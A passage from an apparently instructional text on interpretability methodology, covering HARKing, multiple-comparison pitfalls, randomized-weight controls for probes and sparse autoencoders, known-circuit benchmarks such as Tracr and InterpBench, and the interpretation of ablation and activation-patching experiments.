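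Saphra proposes repeating an analysis on copies of the network saved during training, and gives an example from her own work. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalized differently. The researchers suspected that training runs got stuck in different regions of the space of possible weights, but one cluster might instead have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. In the saved copies, models near the center of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, which supported the first explanation. But some models did move to the better cluster, so not every run was stuck.

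The simplest comparison is with the network before training, when its weights are still random. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even from an untrained network. Plausibility alone therefore does not show that training created the structure.

Saphra acknowledges several limits of training history as evidence. Simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when some property is present, don't need it. Causal claims need experiments, just as biologists studying antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Two things that develop together during training may also have no causal connection, so researchers can make up just-so stories from training history too. Chen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem by changing when language models developed an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that this development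 caused a later jump in grammatical ability. But this kind of experiment requires control over training, which researchers studying a finished model do not have.

### Choosing the hypothesis after the result

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, coined the phrase "hypothesizing after the results are known" and cited survey data suggesting that some forms of the practice are common, even though many researchers consider them inappropriate. *The Costs of HARKing*, a post, compares the practice to a man firing at a barn wall, painting targets around the bullet holes and claiming to be a good shot. Hindsight bias can lead researchers to HARK without meaning to.

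*When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes three forms of HARKing: building a hypothesis from the results, finding one in the literature afterward, and leaving out hypotheses that failed. Leaving out failed hypotheses is easy to do when naming neurons. A paper can report only the label that worked, so readers don't learn about the others that the researcher tried and dropped.

Selection can also make an explanation in circuit research look more convincing than it should. Researchers may keep the prompts on which the behavior is clearest, or report the logit difference because it shows the effect more clearly than the probability of the right answer. They may also choose a head to explain because its attention pattern is easy to read. Suppose that each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a 5% chance of showing a persuasive pattern by accident, independently of the others. On average, about seven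 heads would show one, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or more than 99.9%. A reader who sees only the chosen head can't tell how many others the researcher looked at.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices can affect the explanation of name completion in GPT-2 small. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the prompts, metric and ablation method, into 15,840 analyses. To guard against hindsight, Mahale registered the plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behavior arises and how many parts are involved.

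Only 7,561 of the analyses produced a statement, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but still left it at 59.4%. Using only one of the two prompt versions barely reduced disagreement.

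Much of this disagreement concerned the size of the circuit. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they were in, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Circuits of equal size were also more consistent than random ones, so the methods' results are not purely random. The study covers one task in one model, and it counts every combination equally, although researchers would prefer some to others. It shows how much freedom analysts have to choose after seeing the results, but it doesn't measure how often they do so.

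In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) reviews twelve costs that Kerr attributed to hypothesizing after the fact and argues that they lack evidence, have other causes, or ignore safeguards such as peer review and public data. The point about safeguards has some force for GPT-2 small, because its weights are public and anyone can test a proposed label, regardless of when the researcher thought of it, but this safeguard only works if someone runs the test.

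### Testing a label

The simplest test is to draw examples at random from all the inputs on which the unit is active. If a label covers a share $p$ of these inputs, the chance that it fits all of $n$ random examples is $p^n$. For the football label and 20 examples, this is $0.08^{20}$, or practically zero. If a label fits all 20, the researcher can be 95% confident that it covers at least 86% of the active inputs, because $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. But this works only if the researcher chooses the label before drawing the examples, because otherwise they can keep broadening it until it fits.

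Some recent work samples more widely when writing labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes examples from four bands of activation strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) combines top examples with examples from every quarter of the range, then tests the labels on separate articles.

Random sampling cannot reveal what a dataset leaves out, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. A second dataset is useful if it separates things that usually occur together in the first. For example, history books that don't mention sport would show that the football neuron also responds to dates.

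Some properties of text occur together so often that researchers have to write inputs that separate them. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, is full of words like "wait" and "therefore". Earlier studies identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this made 45% to 90% of the features significantly more active, although some of the increases were small.

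They then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. A language model proposed what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and rewordings of real reasoning that did not activate it. It found both kinds for every feature, and none of the 248 was still classified as a reasoning feature.

This is a strict standard. The search could stop after three counterexamples of each kind. These are enough to refute the claim that a feature responds only to reasoning, but they do not show how often the label fails on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also note that a network's reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would meet the standard.

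When a label fails, the researcher has to find out why. Kim and colleagues separate cases where the label missed a pattern in the examples, such as a shared topic or word ending, from cases where the examples have no coherent pattern. A better label is enough in the first case, as it would be for the football neuron. In the second case, the researcher may need to look for a different unit.

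## Testing methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can test an explanation method on a system that, unlike GPT-2 small, has a known right answer. They know that a network with random weights contains nothing created by training, and they can check an explanation of a designed machine against its design. If a method gives a convincing but wrong explanation of such a system, the plausibility of its explanations of other systems is weak evidence that they are correct.

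A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a network has learned a mechanism if the method often produces convincing explanations for networks that haven't. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has learned some mechanism, and the method produces a convincing explanation for 90% of the networks that have learned it. If it also does so for 80% of the networks that haven't, then by Bayes' rule a convincing explanation raises the probability only to 53%. If it does so for just 5% of them, the probability rises to 95%. To find out which case applies, the researcher has to run the method on networks that haven't learned the mechanism, because studying the explanation more closely won't show it.

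### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested whether the scanner's signal differed between photographs and rest in each of 8,064 small blocks of space, called voxels. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand tests (p < 0.001). Sixteen voxels met this threshold, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

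At that threshold, noise should make about $8{,}064 \times 0.001 \approx 8$ voxels look active. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.999^{8064}$, or 99.97%. The salmon had twice the expected number, but neighboring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to come in clusters. Clustering also makes them look more like a brain region.

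The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% would require a p-value below $0.05 / 8{,}064$, or about 0.000006, for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections, and neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. When they later published the study as a journal article, they reported that 193 of 260 brain-scan studies from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage* had made such corrections.

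A sparse autoencoder trained on a network's activations can have 73,728 features. A researcher who tests each one for an association with some concept at p < 0.001 should expect about 74 to pass by chance, and the best of these may look very convincing.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Random networks became a common test of explanation methods after work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on the classifier at all. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and separately trained networks on randomly assigned labels (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both cases.

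Some maps hardly changed when the weights became random. The simplest kind, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed a lot. But when the method also multiplied this sensitivity by the pixel's value, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, because the multiplication puts the original picture back into the map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Many of the methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero even for a network trained on random labels, whose predictions were no better than chance.

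Adebayo and colleagues compare these saliency maps to edge detection, which outlines the objects in any picture without a model or training data. A person who sees a bird outlined will tend to think the classifier used the bird. The map seems right because it matches where the person already knew the bird was, whether or not it depends on the classifier.

Later researchers have used the check on their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps changed greatly once the weights were random. But the result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. For some of the original methods, numerical measures detected a change even though the maps looked very similar.

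### Comparing a trained network with random copies

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) showed something similar with a language model. They gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

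The probe had found real information, whereas the salmon's active voxels were noise. Even a random network represents each word with its own consistent list of numbers, so its activations differ between "wonderful" and "dreadful", and a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. Concluding that BERT had learned about sentiment would still be a mistake, and correcting for multiple tests would not prevent it, because the association is not a coincidence.

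Méloux and colleagues instead propose comparing the trained network with random copies of itself. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the accuracy of a probe. They repeat the whole analysis on $B$ copies with random weights, which gives scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

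where the second term on top is the number of random copies that scored at least as well as the trained network. If 3 of 100 copies did so, the p-value would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are just enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

The test changed the results of three probing experiments, each with 100 random copies:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies. The advantage over random copies did grow in the later layers.
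- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers still gave significant results, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with guessing.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M, a small open language model.** The researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token. From the embeddings alone, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, this fell to 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant.

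In the third result, the control shows that the layers contribute something, but that much of the information the probe found was already in the embeddings. Without the control, a researcher might credit the layers with all of it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders in the same way. The tests used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and several versions of each with random weights. For every autoencoder, a language model labeled 100 features from examples, then used each label to judge whether marks in other texts correctly showed where the feature was active.

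In the smallest models, the random versions had relatively low label scores, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations were often similar too. Label scores fell to about chance in another control, where the researchers replaced the embeddings with fresh noise each time a token appeared, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

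The average score does not show how the features of trained and random models differed. In later layers, features of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those of random models mostly stayed specific to one or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "tasks" is very easy to label, so it gets a high score even though the network has done almost nothing. The trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

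Even the simple features could receive impressive labels. One feature of a random model was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model's label described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". This label gave the examples a shared meaning, but the feature was only responding to the text "Stark".

Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why autoencoders find clear features in random networks. Suppose a list of activations $x$ mixes a few ingredients out of many, so that $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the ingredients' directions. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions, but the same few ingredients are active, so an autoencoder may still be able to separate them. Real layers do more than multiply, and experiments on small random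 networks suggest that they may even make activations sparser. The researchers leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

This result counts more against the scores than against sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues do not claim that the autoencoders miss what training adds, and they cite earlier work in which label scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In the newsletter post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga also notes that not all of the paper's results are negative. But a high average score alone does not show that the features come from training.

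Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activations when the feature is active. In one version, the researchers fixed these directions at random. In another, the directions could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

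The looser version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with an average label score of 0.88 against 0.90. It also did as well on an editing test, which checks whether changing some features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. But 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions, so these features were not really random. With the directions completely fixed, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and one type of autoencoder could reproduce only 58% of the variation in the activations, down from 85%.

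Even in this stricter comparison, one measure failed to distinguish the fixed version from the ordinary autoencoder. When the researchers picked the single best feature for predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, both versions reached an accuracy of 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

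### What a randomized control can't show

A result that fails to beat the control isn't necessarily wrong. BERT's early layers do contain information about parts of speech, as Méloux and colleagues point out, but much of it comes from the input and remains after passing through random layers. The comparison measures only what training added, and with a weak probe or too few sentences, it could miss something that training did add.

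An explanation can beat the control and still be false. The imaginary neuron labeled "football scores" might never arise in a random network, yet it responds to any two numbers joined by a dash. The test would correctly show that training created something, but the label would still be wrong. Several incompatible explanations of one trained network could all pass the test.

A network with random weights is too easy a control for some explanations. GPT-2 small with random weights would have no consistent preference for "Mary" over "John", so there would be no behavior for a circuit to explain, and almost any account of name completion would look better on the trained model. Comparing a proposed circuit with random circuits inside the same trained model can therefore be a more demanding test. Random networks are not an easy control for every causal method, though. Méloux and colleagues cite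 a proof that existing causal abstraction methods, which match a network to a simpler algorithm, can in general produce explanations of random networks.

Researchers also have to choose what to randomize. Keeping the trained embeddings tests only the later layers, while randomizing everything tests the whole network. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights drawn to match the average and spread of the trained model's weights gave results closer to the trained model's than networks as they were before training. A researcher could therefore make a finding look stronger by picking the more favorable control after seeing the results. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which control they used, and call passing such a test "a very low bar".

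### Looking for Donkey Kong in a microprocessor

A method that correctly finds nothing in a random network may still misdescribe a system that has a mechanism. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, from single transistors to whole programs. The researchers had an accurate simulation of its 3,510 transistors and could record or change anything in it while it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

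They first removed transistors one at a time, much as interpretability researchers ablate attention heads, and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some transistors mattered only to *Donkey Kong*. They carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the game happens to need while starting up, so someone who didn't know the chip might wrongly call them Donkey Kong transistors, even though the game does fail without them.

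They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel. A few followed it closely, just as some neurons in an animal's visual system respond to particular brightness levels. But none of the five they present directly helps set the pixel's brightness. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game, which also differed in brightness.

Other methods gave partly correct results. One predicts each region's activity from the past activity of other regions. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another summarized all the transistors' activity as six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them does not explain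 how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found structure in the chip without giving a satisfying understanding of it. They relied on their own judgment rather than a score, and they already knew how the chip worked, which may have made the misleading results easier to recognize. They also describe their use of the methods as naive. A neuroscientist might have tested more than three games, and Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. A fairer test would give the recordings to analysts who don't know what the system is and then score their explanations.

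Unlike a neural network, a chip has parts that engineers designed to have separate functions. This should make the chip easier to understand, but it may depend more on single parts than a network that can work around missing ones.

### Transformers with a known circuit

To test methods on a more relevant system, researchers can build a transformer whose workings they already know. In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". For the text "x a x x", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The transformer can mark each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then average the marks using an attention head that attends equally to all positions so far. Researchers who analyze this transformer can check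 their explanation against the program.

However, compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several features in overlapping activations. A method could do well on these networks simply because they contain so little else to find.

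Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They first assigned each step of a program to a part of the transformer, then trained it to meet three requirements:

1. It gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. When the researchers patch in a part's activation from another input, the output changes in the same way as when they make the corresponding change in the program.
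3. When they patch a part outside the circuit, the output does not change.

The third requirement was new, and it proved necessary. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and only one of the transformer's three parts is meant to carry out the computation. Under the first two requirements alone, the other two parts can still affect the output, in which case the supposed circuit is not the whole mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues left out the third requirement, parts outside the circuit did have large effects.

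The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 models. One contains a simplified version of the name-completion circuit, with duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover steps. This three-step explanation is equally plausible for that model and for GPT-2 small, but it is a hypothesis about GPT-2 small, whereas it is true of the InterpBench model because the researchers trained the model to work that way.

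Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically, scoring how well each separated connections inside the known circuit from those outside it. ACDC, which removes connections and checks whether the output changes, did significantly better than three of the others, including subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier evaluation had found these two methods about equally good, but it relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, which may be wrong.

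The fourth competitor, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The method uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, to estimate the effect of patching. A simpler version did poorly.

These rankings may not carry over to ordinary networks. The gradients in the InterpBench models were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they met the patching requirements perfectly. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. ACDC may also have had an advantage, because the training made the models respond cleanly to the kind of intervention ACDC uses.

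Some evidence suggests that the models are realistic. In one comparison, their weights were distributed much more like those of a normally trained transformer than those of a compiled one. They also behaved more like normally trained transformers when researchers ablated the parts that ACDC had rejected. But they are tiny, and each does only one task, while a language model does many at once with the same parts. The choice of test also affects whether the known circuit appears correct. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs, parts outside the circuit affected the output too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable.

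Sparse autoencoders need a different benchmark because the InterpBench models have too few features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions at a time, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations. But the best type, TopK, recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all common ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200. The researchers had chosen the directions independently of one another, whereas concepts in real text are related. They also ran tests on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that uses more realistic artificial data.

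Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That is probably true if the method fails because it can't separate a circuit from the rest of the network. It is less clear if the method fails because gradients in InterpBench's networks are unusually small, since ordinary networks may not have such small gradients. A good score is also limited evidence, because a method that can find one circuit in a tiny transformer may not find the right one among the many in a language model.

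## Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a part of a network matters, researchers interfere with it and watch the output. The basic experiment has four steps.

1. Choose a behavior and a way to measure it, such as the logit difference on name-completion sentences.
2. Run the model normally and record the measurement.
3. Run it again on the same input, but overwrite one part's activation and let the later layers compute from the new value.
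4. Compare the two measurements, and repeat on many inputs.

If an explanation correctly identifies an attention head as important to a behavior, overwriting the head's activation should change that behavior. The size of the change depends heavily on what the researcher replaces the activation with.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

| Ablation | Replacement | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
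| Zero | Zeros | The behavior survives when the part adds nothing |
| Mean | The part's average activation over a dataset | The behavior survives when the part adds the same typical value every time |
| Resampling | The part's activation on another, randomly chosen input | The behavior does not depend on what the part computes from this particular input |

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes the case for resampling. People who call a part of a model unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the behavior. Later layers may still need its activations to have their usual size and spread, so replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck the model even if the claim were true. Resampling preserves the usual size and spread and breaks only the link to the current input.

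Zero and mean ablation can push the model into states it never normally reaches. Suppose a part outputs +5 when the first name is repeated and −5 when the second is. Its average is 0, a value it never produces. Training has not shaped how later layers respond to a 0 there, so the model may get worse or better for reasons unrelated to the information in the part. Resampling would supply +5 or −5, both of which the later layers have handled many times. Redwood Research also objects that a fixed value removes all variation from the part's output and so misrepresents what the part does.

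Researchers have differed in what they substitute for an ablated activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that used zeros and others that used averages, and itself prefers activations from another input.

Resampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every copied value is natural. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about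 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured a shift away from natural activations in three methods that researchers use, including sparse autoencoders. The shift is harmless if it occurs in a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

### Copying an activation between two prompts

In activation patching, the researcher deliberately chooses the input that supplies the replacement activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which GPT-2 should complete with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help find the parts that deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation help find those that deal with the language. An ordinary ablation would disturb both kinds of part. But patching misses any part that does the same thing on both prompts,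 such as one that makes a place name a more likely completion.

Researchers can copy activations in either direction. They can run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore one activation from the clean prompt to see whether the behavior comes back, which many papers call denoising. They can also run the model on the clean prompt and insert one activation from the corrupted prompt to see whether the behavior breaks, which is called noising.

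Here is a worked example with invented logit differences.

- **Clean prompt**, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to": 4.
- **Corrupted prompt**, the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to": −3, because the model now prefers "John".
- **Corrupted prompt with one head's clean activation restored**: 0.5.

Researchers usually divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration:

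$$\frac{0.5-(-3)}{4-(-3)}=\frac{3.5}{7}=0.5$$

A patch that merely scrambled the model, leaving it with no preference between the names, would produce a logit difference of 0 and a normalized effect of 3/7, or 0.43. The head's apparent restoration of half the behavior could therefore be a false positive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend looking at the two answers separately. If the logit for "John" fell and the logit for "Mary" did not rise, the patch may only have disrupted the model.

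Now suppose that inserting the head's corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3.3. This removes 0.7 out of 7, or a tenth of the behavior, whereas inserting the same head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores half of it.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements with two simple circuits. In an OR circuit, either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, so restoring one brings the behavior back, but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. In an AND circuit, the answer needs both heads, so restoring one does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behavior. Restoring a part thus tests whether it is sufficient for the behavior, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. The invented head looks like part of an OR circuit.

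*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes a patch that leaves the output unchanged as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. This overlooks the AND circuit, where the information could be exactly where the researcher looked. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that ablation and patching can disagree even in an idealized model, where every individual patch can flip a decision that no individual ablation flips.

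A successful restoration can also lead researchers to overstate the role of a late component. In a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its clean activation already contains the result of the head's work. This experiment alone could suggest that the neuron produces the prediction by itself. Inserting corrupted activations would show that the head matters too.

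### Parts that matter but seem not to

Wang and colleagues found something like an OR circuit when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and run the later layers on the changed input.

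The total effect should be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 raised the answer's score more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less when ablation had already reduced it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. These figures average over replacement activations from 15 other prompts, because the effect of a single replacement varied a lot.

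DeepMind trained this model without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the reason for GPT-2's backup heads, and McGrath and colleagues write that their result disproves this explanation. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, but a network doesn't need it to develop this kind of redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text, and looked for self-repair. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the contribution. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping.

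Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm, the step in which a transformer divides its list of numbers by a measure of their overall size before computing its final scores. Removing a helpful head's output tends to reduce that size, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining contributions, even though nothing has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this step, though they treat the figure only as an indication of scale. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the amplification occurred 91% of the time with resampling ablation and every time with zero ablation. The choice of replacement can therefore change how important a head looks.

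Removing a head can also lower the right answer's score by less than the head added, because later neurons stop counteracting it. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect, and that these neurons differ between prompts.

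The backup name movers are less distinct from the ordinary name movers than their label suggests. On more general text, they can move names with nothing ablated. Rushing and Nanda propose that an earlier part of the model produces a signal that a name needs moving, and that the first head able to use it moves the name and cancels the signal. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began moving names too. The proposal is speculative, and some other kinds of head, including induction heads, do not seem to have substitutes. Still, the word "backup" described what these heads did in one set of sentences after one kind of ablation, and readers could easily have taken it as a description of their function.

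A small effect from ablating one part is therefore weak evidence that the part is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches usually still work, because repair is incomplete and the most important parts matter far more than the rest. Their view is reasonable if 30% of a large effect remains after repair, but only 5% remained for the three name movers. Measuring direct effects as well would have revealed the name movers' role, as Wang and colleagues' earlier patching of single contributions did.

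### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Patching can also make a part of the network look important when the network does not use it as the patch suggests. The best-known cases involve patching only some of the information in an activation.

A property such as which name comes first may correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can patch along that direction and leave everything else unchanged. They often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts it until patching along it changes the output as their hypothesis predicts. The search therefore optimizes for the same result that would otherwise count as confirmation for the hypothesis.

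Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network small enough to check by hand to show what can go wrong. The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

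The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for $x = 1$ and (5, 0, 5) for $x = 5$. Patching $h_3$ from the second run into the first gives 5, the network's output for $x = 5$. But patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The two inputs give different values of $h_1$, which normally doesn't affect the output, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in $h_2$. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that this direction carries the input through the network.

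In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that determines which name the name movers attend to. They used DAS to find a direction in the MLP of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and tested it on sentences with new names and templates. They also found a direction in the list of numbers that layer 8 passes on, where the signal should be. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

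| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | List after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" of the MLP direction is the part that the next step of the computation discards. Removing it should have changed nothing, but it eliminated most of the effect. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer, which is hard to explain if the MLP normally delivers the signal. The direction in the list, whose disconnected part is whatever the name movers can't read, passed every version of the test. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect than the original, so a working patch doesn't prove that training put the signal there.

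In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, disagree with this reading and argue that the test also rejects genuine directions. Even the direction of $h_3$ in the small network has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part and repeated the patch from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

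This objection depends on a detail of scaling. What remains of the $h_3$ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the figure of 1.8 comes from using it at that reduced length. The patching formula that Makelov and colleagues give requires a direction of length 1, which here is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The two sets of hidden values differ by (4, 0, 4), so the output rises by

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \times \sqrt{5} = 4$$

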